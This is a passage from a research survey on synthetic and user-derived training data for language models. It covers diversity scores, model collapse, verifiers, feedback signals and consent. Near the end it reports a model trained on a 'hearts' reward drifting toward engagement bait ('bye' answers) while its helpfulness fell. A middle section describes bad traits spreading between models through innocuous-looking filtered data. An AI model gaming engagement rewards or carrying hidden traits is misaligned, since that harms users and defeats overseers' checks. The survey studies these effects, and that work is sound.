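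A reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, makes the similarity figures less alarming. The original study gave a reference point of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. The reanalysis measured pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains.

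The recheck did confirm that the river metaphor is common. It appeared in 90% of the original answers that could be rechecked, from 43 models, and in 81% of new answers from 15 more recent models. Nobody has a good human comparison, and people like that metaphor too. But whether people share the habit matters little to a developer who wants varied data. If five models each write about rivers 80% of the time, 80% of their pooled answers will be about rivers. Neither study tested generated tasks, where models with different training might differ more.

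### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt may help more than changing the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to the people who compare responses for preference data. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model found more probable. If a reward model learns this preference for the familiar, reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of equally good answers from *p* to something proportional to

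*p*^(1 + α/β)

where α is the strength of the preference and β is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Like a lower temperature, this makes likely answers even more likely.

Their remedy is to ask the model once for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking five times for one joke. For the same total number of answers, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with direct prompting. They also used the method to generate mathematics data and report better results after training on it.

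The probabilities may not be what makes this approach work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with just asking for all the answers to a question that has many. With up to 100 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92.4% of the possible answers without probabilities and 93.8% with them. GPT-4o covered 92.8% without them and 87.2% with them. Both requests produce a list, so the model can see what it has already written. When it has to start afresh each time, it can be very repetitive. In one case from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that was supposed to vary its digits gave a 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

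A prompt can also raise a diversity score without producing many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of different ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but much of the increase in effective rank probably came from phrasing.

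### Spread within a set is not coverage

Friedman and Dieng say the Vendi score has the advantage of needing no reference data, and they recommend using it alongside a measure of quality. Without reference data, however, a score can only measure how much the tasks in a set differ from each other. A thousand exam questions on unrelated subjects would score well even if users never asked anything like them, while a set that matched what people send would score lower for its size because it would contain thousands of similar requests to improve a paragraph. Adding random nonsense to either set would probably raise its score.

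To measure coverage, a developer has to compare the task set with requests from users. Patel and colleagues did part of this for FineInstructions by adjusting the odds of choosing each template, so that the mix of simple and complex templates matched four collections of chatbot requests. This brought the complexity of the tasks closer to real use, but the adjustment didn't account for their subjects.

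## Does training again and again on model-written tasks narrow the model?

A diversity score describes a single set of tasks. If developers train a model on that set and have it write the next one, a gap in the first set can carry over into the second and grow. Researchers study this with a recursive set-up. A model trained on human data (generation 0) writes a dataset, generation 1 trains on that dataset and writes another, and so on.

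Self-Instruct keeps GPT-3's parameters fixed while the task pool grows, so its loop isn't recursive in this sense. It would become recursive if the fine-tuned model wrote the tasks for its successor. The problem that can then arise is usually called model collapse. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how likely it is, partly because researchers define it differently.

### How rare tasks disappear

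Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is a refund dispute, each generation writes 1,000 tasks, and each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. The first set contains no dispute with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If this set contains no disputes and replaces the old data, the next model never writes one, nor does any later model. If the set does contain one, the next generation runs a similar risk of losing disputes, so the losses add up.

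| Generations | Chance that disputes are gone for good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Disputes disappear in this calculation by chance alone, not because it is biased against them. A low frequency can rise again, but once it reaches zero it stays there. In the 16% of cases where disputes survive ten generations, they become about six times as common on average.

Common types of task are much safer. Under the same assumptions, the probability that two randomly chosen tasks are of different types falls by a thousandth per generation, so it takes about 700 generations to halve. Writing more tasks protects more types, but even with 100,000 tasks per generation, types that make up 1 in 100,000 still face the 37% risk.

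If developers add each new set to the old data instead, every dispute in the original set stays in all later training sets. Keeping the old data can't help with a type of dispute that the original set never contained.

Real models don't exactly reproduce how often each type of task appears in their fine-tuning data. A model may still write a task about a refund dispute after fine-tuning on none, because its pretraining data included them. But generators also favour likely text, so rare types may appear less often in their output than in the fine-tuning data.

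### The first widely known result

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse, and use late collapse for the stage when the model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They showed that, with exact copying and full replacement, the process always ends with a single type. Each type's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency, so if refund disputes were one in a thousand of the original tasks, they would have one chance in a thousand of becoming the only task.

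Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of the original text, the model generated the next 64 tokens, and its successor trained on those continuations. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again by 20 to 28 points, leaving the later models clearly worse than the first but still better than the untuned one. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation, the models degraded only slightly.

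As the theory predicts, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have generated. One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers, and by the fifth generation the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages. Recursive training can therefore both lose rare cases and add new mistakes.

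The experiment probably overstates how fast sampling alone would narrow a model, because OPT-125m generated its continuations with beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search looks for highly probable text, which reduces variety in every round.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that nobody deletes the old data in practice. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Over repeated rounds, test error rose with the new stories alone but stayed level or fell with all of them. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

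They also worked out a simple case, linear regression, where a model predicts a number from *d* inputs. Every round has *T* examples, and the answers contain random noise with variance σ². The first model, trained on real data, has an error of

*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

After *n* rounds, the error is

- *n* · *E*₁ if new data replace old data
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) · *E*₁ if data accumulate

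Round *i* supplies a fraction 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*i* as much. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore scaled by 1/*i*². The sum of these factors never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

After ten rounds, replacement gives ten times the original error and accumulation gives 1.55 times. Accumulation does much better, but its tenth model still makes larger errors than the first despite having ten times as much data. The same amount of human data would have cut the error to about a tenth.

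A model can also lose variety while its error stays bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data kept the error from rising quickly, and the generated faces still differed in major ways such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison on instruction data. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia. Replacement led to collapse at all three model sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, and accumulation avoided it. They also tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size, a compromise for developers who lack the compute to train on an ever larger pool. The error rose faster than with full accumulation but usually levelled off.

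For numbers drawn from a normal distribution, they calculated how much of the original variance survives endless accumulation. With *m* numbers per round, the surviving share is

sin(π/√*m*) / (π/√*m*)

This is 84% for ten numbers per round and 98% for a hundred. With replacement it is zero.

Generated examples can make a model worse even when they don't cause collapse. When Kazdan and colleagues had 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding roughly a thousand generated ones improved the model. With more human examples, adding generated ones almost always made it worse. Sometimes removing all the generated data helped more than doubling the human data did. But developers normally filter generated examples for quality, and Kazdan and colleagues didn't.

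### Why a small share can still do harm

*Strong Model Collapse* reaches a gloomier conclusion. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that harm persists unless the generated share of the training data shrinks towards zero. In their simplest case, again linear regression, the error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the generated share, and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the generated answers is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so improvement eventually stops.

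They warn in their abstract that as little as 1% of generated data can have this effect. In the formula, if σ² and *c*² are both 1, a generated share of 10% adds 0.01 to the error, which equals the first term at 100 examples per input. A share of 1% adds only 0.0001, which equals the first term at 10,000 examples per input. So even a small share of generated data limits how far the error can fall, but a developer with limited data may never get near that limit. In their test with GPT-2 and children's stories, moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement. They expect a plateau to follow, but the test did not show one.

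The two theories mostly disagree because they start from different assumptions.

| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the generated answers | New random noise in each round, passed on to later models | A systematic gap that stays the same size |
| What increases | The number of rounds | The amount of data |
| Generated share | Rises towards 100% | Stays fixed |
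| Meaning of collapse | Error grows without limit | More data stops reducing error |

Both results can therefore hold for the same model, because its error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would have been with human data alone. In the accumulation theory, the first model's mistakes shrink as it gets more human data, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues hold the size of the generator's mistakes constant. Their assumption fits a generator that has wrongly learned that buyers lose all their rights after thirty days, since it will repeat that mistake in every answer on the subject. Random noise better describes occasional slips in arithmetic.

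Researchers have not settled how much human data is enough. Fu (2025) showed in *A Theoretical Perspective* that a constant share of real data ensures convergence for transformers that learn from examples in their prompt. But *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed shares as insufficient and treats the required amount as an open question. The standard advice is to keep some human data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it and warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many.

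### Can a verifier prevent collapse?

A developer can also check what the model writes before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested this on answers to given questions, using a small model trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which a program can check. The model's normal answers were right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates per question, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. So the model could often produce a right answer, but its own probabilities were a poor way to pick that answer out.

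Training on ten million unchecked answers produced a worse model than the one that wrote them. Training only on correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share *p* of the answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, training succeeds if

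(1 − *p*) φ > *p* ψ

Correct answers have to outnumber wrong ones after the check. Suppose a generator is wrong 80% of the time and the verifier keeps every correct answer. If the verifier also keeps a fifth of the wrong ones, 20 correct and 16 wrong answers survive out of every 100, which is enough for the model to learn the right rule. If it keeps a third of the wrong ones, about 27 wrong answers survive, and the model learns the wrong rule. Real training doesn't switch so abruptly between success and failure, but the same quantity predicted the results well.

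It also explained a surprising result in a second experiment, in which Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles and the team selected some of them for training. Selecting with Llama 3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as picking at random, while selecting with Llama 2 itself worked better. So a stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge of a weaker one's work. Keeping the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best, but that requires people to write a summary of every article.

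These experiments measured accuracy or word overlap, not variety. Llama 2 selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, and repeating that selection over many rounds would probably remove the unusual ones.

### When selection narrows the model

Over many rounds, a verifier's mistakes matter more. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts answers close to its estimate of the truth. At first, filtering removes noise and the model improves. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including any errors in it. With a stricter verifier, the model converges to the same estimate at a different speed.

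Still, the early gains can be large. An image model that had seen only 500 real handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds of training with a verifier, while the same loop without a verifier degraded severely. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) says that verification shifts collapse towards the output the verifier favours. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, since developers can test a verifier on held-out cases before relying on it.

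Selecting by preference can narrow a model even if nothing it writes is wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are formal and half are chatty, and a judge who sees one of each picks the formal one 60% of the time. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers and its successor trains on the winners. If *f* is the share of formal answers, two formal answers meet with probability *f*² and a mixed pair with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). The next share is

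*f*² + 0.6 · 2*f*(1 − *f*) = *f* (1.2 − 0.2*f*)

Starting from 50%, this gives 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Chatty answers almost disappear, even though the judge preferred them 40% of the time.

This is a small case of a result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). If a model trains only on selected output, the process can't settle until all the remaining answers are equally preferred. Mixing in fixed reference data changes the outcome. In the example, if the reference data are half formal and half chatty, the long-run share of formal answers depends on how much of each training set is reference data.

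| Reference data | Formal answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |

With enough reference data, the model reaches the same mix of outputs wherever it starts. Wei, Xie and colleagues proved that this holds even when the judges' tastes shift towards what the model shows them, as users' tastes might. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) gives similar guarantees for judges who disagree with each other.

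Selecting answers with a pass/fail test should reduce variety less than selecting them by preference score. Programs that pass the same tests are equally likely to be kept, though rare ones can still disappear by chance. A reward model seldom gives two answers the same score, and the effects of small differences add up over the rounds.

Selecting tasks is also difficult because it requires knowing what the full range should look like. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points out that several selection methods need access to the whole target distribution. If a developer applies them to a narrow local dataset, the selected tasks will have the same gaps as that dataset.

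### Requests and answers can narrow separately

Pretraining text has no separate request, so when a model writes it, that model writes everything the next model trains on. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* that models pretrained on larger shares of synthetic text did worse. Models pretrained on FineInstructions did better than models pretrained on the original documents, but FineInstructions copied most of its answers from those documents and ran for only one round.

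The requests and answers in instruction data can come from different sources, and only the part the model writes goes through the repeated cycle of generation and training.

| Requests | Answers | Example | What the loop can narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | From the model | The news summaries | Answers |
| From the model | Checked by a stronger model | KITE | Mainly requests |
| From the model | From the same model | Magpie, if repeated | Both |

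Much of the theory covers only the first row. In the regression formulas of Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob, the questions never change and only the answers are synthetic. Shumailov and colleagues likewise had their models continue the original text in every generation. These results show how wrong the answers become, but not whether some kinds of question, such as those about refunds, disappear.

The usual measurements could also easily miss a lost request type. If refund disputes make up 1 in 1,000 test examples and a model's loss on them doubles from 1 to 2, the average loss rises by 0.001. A developer would have to test rare types separately to notice the change.

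The KITE experiments address the question more directly because the model being trained wrote the requests. Although Luo and colleagues kept the old data and had a stronger model check the answers, adding plain Self-Instruct tasks left three small models 0.5 to 0.8 points below versions trained on the human data alone. The models were still slightly better than before training, so they had not collapsed to the point of being useless, but the averages may hide a widening gap between strong and weak skills.

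A fixed list of topics or personas offers some protection that accumulation doesn't, because a program can keep picking a topic such as "returning faulty goods" in every generation, even if the previous model had stopped writing about it. The model can still narrow what it writes under each topic.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on traits through data that never mention them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. Bad behaviour could spread this way too, even after the team filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

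The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model. This is probably because models with the same starting parameters respond to training in similar ways, so imitating the teacher on any task moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Recursive training usually meets this condition, because each generation tends to start from the same base model as the one that wrote its data. Filtering the tasks for signs of a bad trait would not stop it from spreading this way, because the text would contain no such signs. Using a generator with a different base model should block most of this transmission, but it would not remove mistakes that are visible in the text.

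## What is collected from a deployed model's users, and with whose consent?

People who use a model send requests that no generator produced, so their data can restore kinds of tasks that have disappeared from generated datasets. This deployment data includes the users' requests, the model's answers, and whatever the users said or did next. Developers would like to use those reactions to judge the answers, but most users never say what they thought.

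### Two chatbots that learned from conversations

Collecting training data from a deployed model's users predates InstructGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk that collected its own training examples. After each message from its partner, a classifier estimated the partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.5, the partner's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. Otherwise the chatbot apologized and asked what it should have said, and it later trained to predict the partner's answer.

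The team used 60,000 examples of each kind and tested how often the chatbot picked the right reply out of 20. When the chatbot had only 20,000 ordinary examples from conversations between people, adding the new data raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. The replies about mistakes were more useful, and 20,000 of them helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied partners. Training on the chatbot's own replies lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%, even when the team kept only those that seemed to have been well received.

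The partners were paid crowdworkers, and imitating them only works for small talk, where both sides do the same thing. If a user asked for a refund letter, an assistant trained to imitate users would ask for one too instead of writing it.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public website that Meta opened in August 2022 to collect conversations and feedback from adults in the United States. Visitors first agreed to terms that allowed Meta to release conversations for research, but they could untick a box to keep a conversation out. They could give any message a thumbs up or down, and a thumbs down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude".

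The site collected 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, which Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. A classifier labeled about 30% of the participants as people who tried to trip up the model or sent toxic messages. Crowdworkers then rated a sample of the model's messages. They judged 89.7% of the messages users had liked to be good, but also 82.5% of those users hadn't rated, so a like added little information about quality. They also judged 45.8% of the messages that users had reported as inappropriate to be good. The retrained model gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. The improvement can't all be credited to user data, because the training also used the crowdworkers' labels.

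### What each signal leaves out

A rating is explicit feedback because the user gives it on purpose. Most other signals are implicit, which means the developer infers the user's opinion from their behaviour.

| Signal | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs down on the letter | What was wrong with it |
| Follow-up message | "Make it shorter" | Whether a short letter would have been better for anyone else |
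| Correction | "I paid £80, not £60" | Whether the user is right |
| Regenerated answer | The user presses a button for another version | Whether the first was bad or the user was curious |
| Kept or deleted edit | The user deletes the last paragraph | Whether the user read the rest |
| Task outcome | The shop pays | Whether the letter made the difference |

Users rarely rate a deployed model's responses. BlenderBot 3's users rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages, and 69% of users never rated any. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* that Nvidia's question-answering assistant for staff received 495 thumbs down in three months, or about 2% of queries at its usual rate of roughly 2,000 a week. One employee who asked how many vacation days Nvidia gives in Canada could see that the answer was bad, but not that the system had sent the question to the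 component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies.

Follow-up messages are far more common, but estimates of how many contain feedback vary. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled about 82% as expressing no opinion of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports feedback signals in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages.

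Part of the difference arises because Liu and her co-authors counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as negative feedback. A stricter reader might call some of those the next step in a conversation. Automatic sorting also misses a lot of feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of it in the hand-labelled conversations.

Complaints are also concentrated in certain conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges studied, but in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations they did so at least 70% of the time. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). A developer who collects only requests that led to complaints will therefore get too many technical requests relative to writing requests.

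Users' corrections are more informative than ratings, and they are common. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from public chats, and newer chats tended to contain more. But many corrections apply only to the user who makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They had a model decide which feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. When a small model revised its answers, it fixed the problem in 53% of cases with the feedback that passed and 26% without it, though people often disagreed with the automatic judge about what counted as fixed.

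Regenerated answers are harder to assess because there seems to be no public count of how often users request them. The log also doesn't show which version a user copied, unless the developer records that too.

Programmers leave better traces, because version control records which lines they keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, and users committed 59.4% of the code that the agents wrote. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code. The agents may have written better code in these sessions, or the users may have checked it less carefully. The second explanation looks at least partly right, because this code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves.

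Whether code lasts also depends on the project. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that 77.2% of lines written by the agent Cursor were still there three weeks later, compared with 91.7% of lines written by people and 96.1% of those written by GitHub's Copilot. Within the same projects, only Copilot's survival rate still differed from people's. A model developer who treated every deleted line as a mistake would partly be training on how fast each project changes.

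The outcome of a task would be the best signal, but it usually happens outside the chat. It is hard to tell from a transcript even whether the chatbot completed the task. Two people who judged this for Hicke and Tomlinson agreed on only 62% of the conversations in their sample.

### From a log to a training set

Raw logs need a good deal of work before anyone can train on them. A typical pipeline has six steps:

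1. **Logging.** The system stores each request and answer. Nvidia's also stores which component handled the query, how the system reworded it and which documents it found. Without those records, nobody could have traced the vacation question to the wrong component.
2. **Removing personal data.** A program deletes details such as email addresses and account numbers. It will more easily miss a sentence that identifies someone by their job and their illness.
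3. **Removing duplicates, automated traffic and sabotage.** OpenAI's cap on prompts per organization did some of this for InstructGPT. Meta tested filters for trolls on a benchmark where half of the users were malicious. Ordinary training led to an error rate of 31%, and removing suspicious users as well as suspicious messages cut it to 12%.
4. **Grouping requests.** People or a model sort the requests by topic or by what went wrong. Nvidia's team traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the wrong component and an estimated 3.2% to bad rewording.
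5. **Sampling rare groups.** If a million logged requests include 100 refund disputes, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Taking up to 50 requests from each group gives 50.
6. **Writing or checking a better response.** The logged answer may be the one the user complained about, so a person or a stronger model writes a new one. Someone also has to check the complaint.

The last step matters more than its size suggests. Peng and colleagues found that users often complain when a model rightly refuses a request. They corrected about 572 such labels in a set of 186,000 and trained a reward model on the result. On test prompts where refusing was right, it preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time. Without the corrections, it did so 28.5% of the time. (Some methods skip the sorting and train directly on whatever the user wrote next, as Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026)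 do in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*.)

Nvidia's team fixed the two faults it had found. To choose the component, it replaced a model with 70 billion parameters with a fine-tuned one with 8 billion, which was right 96% of the time with 70% less delay. Accuracy at rewording queries improved by 3.7%, but the team measured this on synthetic examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model handles what employees type. The team had too few real mistakes to train on, so it used the ones it had analyzed to generate more, expanding the set to 5,000 examples and holding some back for testing.

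### The public record

Companies rarely publish their logs, so much of the research depends on WildChat. Its first release had a million conversations with ChatGPT. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes each user's country, state and hashed IP address.

Hicke and Tomlinson tried to use those addresses to follow individual users. They first dropped addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations, because several people probably shared them. This removed 3,099 addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations. The remaining 1.8 million addresses had 2.5 million conversations, about 1.4 each, so WildChat provides little evidence of how any one person's requests change.

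WildChat's mix of tasks is also unusual. By late summer 2024, 55.3% of its tasks were requests to generate text, nearly five times the share in Bing Copilot, and 16.6% were simple lookups, about a third of Copilot's share. Copilot isn't a neutral baseline, since people go to a search engine to look things up. But WildChat's tasks were most like those of Copilot's heaviest users, who brought more complex and professional tasks. Those users had differed from the others from early on, so heavy users' requests can't be used to infer what occasional users want.

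WildChat also leaves out people who wouldn't publish their conversations, perhaps because they were asking about an embarrassing illness or a dispute with an employer. Researchers still use it to make broad claims about users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025), for example, uses it to examine whether users' ideas are becoming less varied. SWE-chat is similarly limited to developers who work in public and chose to install a logging tool, and about 69% of its data comes from one agent, Claude Code.

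### Who agreed to this?

Users of WildChat and BlenderBot 3 knew before typing anything that researchers wanted their conversations. Commercial chatbots mostly rely on settings for consent. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The policies often leave out essential information, so this finding is not certain. Some of the developers keep the data indefinitely.

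In August 2025 Anthropic asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. It extended data storage to five years for those who agreed and kept it at 30 days for those who didn't. The change did not apply to businesses or to developers using Claude's programming interface (API). OpenAI made a similar distinction in March 2023, when it stopped training on API customers' data unless they opted in. For ChatGPT and Codex, users' settings and opt-outs determine whether OpenAI trains on their data.

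King and colleagues object that developers may train on health and biometric data in chats, and on uploaded files. A default setting is weak evidence of consent if people don't know it exists. Chats can also include text from people who had no setting to change, such as a shop employee whose emails a customer pastes in. Deleting a chat later doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

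Developers also have a serious case for collection. Shuster and colleagues argue that paid work doesn't scale and may not reflect what real users care about. Xu and colleagues add that a model trained only on crowdworkers' conversations may not stay safe with the public, who behave differently. Both arguments are convincing, but they support collecting from people who have knowingly agreed as much as they support collecting by default. Collecting by default yields more data, from a less select group of users.

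### Who drops out of the data

Any form of choice changes the mix of requests. Suppose a kind of request makes up a share *p* of what the model receives. If the developer may keep a fraction *a* of those requests and a fraction *b* of all others, the share in the collected data is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If 2% of requests concern disputes at work, and users allow training on 30% of these but 80% of the rest, disputes make up only about 0.8% of the collected data. A developer who knows both consent rates can correct for this by giving the collected disputes more weight. Weighting can't correct for tasks that are never collected, such as checking a company's unpublished accounts, if the only customers who send them are businesses whose data is excluded from training. Collecting more consumer data won't supply these tasks either.

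People who give up on a model also disappear from the data. A user who gets a useless refund letter may close the window without comment, leaving a log much like that of a satisfied user. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues captured had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. They estimated that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and each deserved a zero.

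## How does a conversation become a change in the model?

A cleaned log contains a request *x*, an answer *y*, and whatever the user said or did next, *o*. To train on it, a developer has to work out which tokens of the answer should become more likely and which less. Methods differ a lot in how much of the information in *o* they use.

### Training on approved answers

The simplest method fine-tunes the model on the answers that a judge approved. It leaves out rejected answers, so training never directly makes them less likely. If the judge approves a bad answer, it gets as much weight in training as a good one.

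Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this over long periods. A model with 0.6 billion parameters tried 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. The table gives average scores out of 100 on held-out tasks. The model started at 13.

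| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

In separate year-long runs, models that used the user's reaction to judge their own attempts ended with an average score of 5, while one that trained on true outcomes scored 61. A model that trains on a failure produces more failures, and the judge accepts some of those too. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81).

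Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read the user's reaction but never saw the attempt. With simulated users who reacted roughly as people do, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts that the judge had counted as successes because the user gave up politely, with phrases like "thank you so much for trying to help me!" A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it kept four of five runs close to the ones with true outcomes for two weeks. It accepted few attempts, though, and those runs also declined over the next six weeks.

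These are tiny models learning a narrow skill. They learned little beyond finishing a purchase. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they bought something in 99% of test tasks, up from 19%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A larger model might well still work after three bad examples.

The source of the answers also matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the logged answers in WildFeedback without filtering them, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had written some of those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

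### Reward models fitted to reactions

A developer can instead train a reward model to predict how users will react, then use it to score new answers, including answers to requests that never got a reaction. Peng and colleagues trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on user reactions from WildChat, without any preference pairs. On standard benchmarks, these models did as well as conventional reward models or better, and they beat some with 70 billion parameters.

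Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the idea on users of Meta AI, Meta's public chatbot, who can leave a heart on an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. The team collected a million answers, raised the share with hearts to 10% so that there were enough to learn from, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict hearts. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that a user had liked but not marked.

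The team chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to come back. If the share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This may only mean that people who enjoy chatbots both leave more hearts and come back more often. The reward model predicted hearts well. When the team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates in live tests.

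Then they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama with three rewards at once. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the model. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
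| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers that include "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts is clearly real, but the 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent when one user may send dozens.

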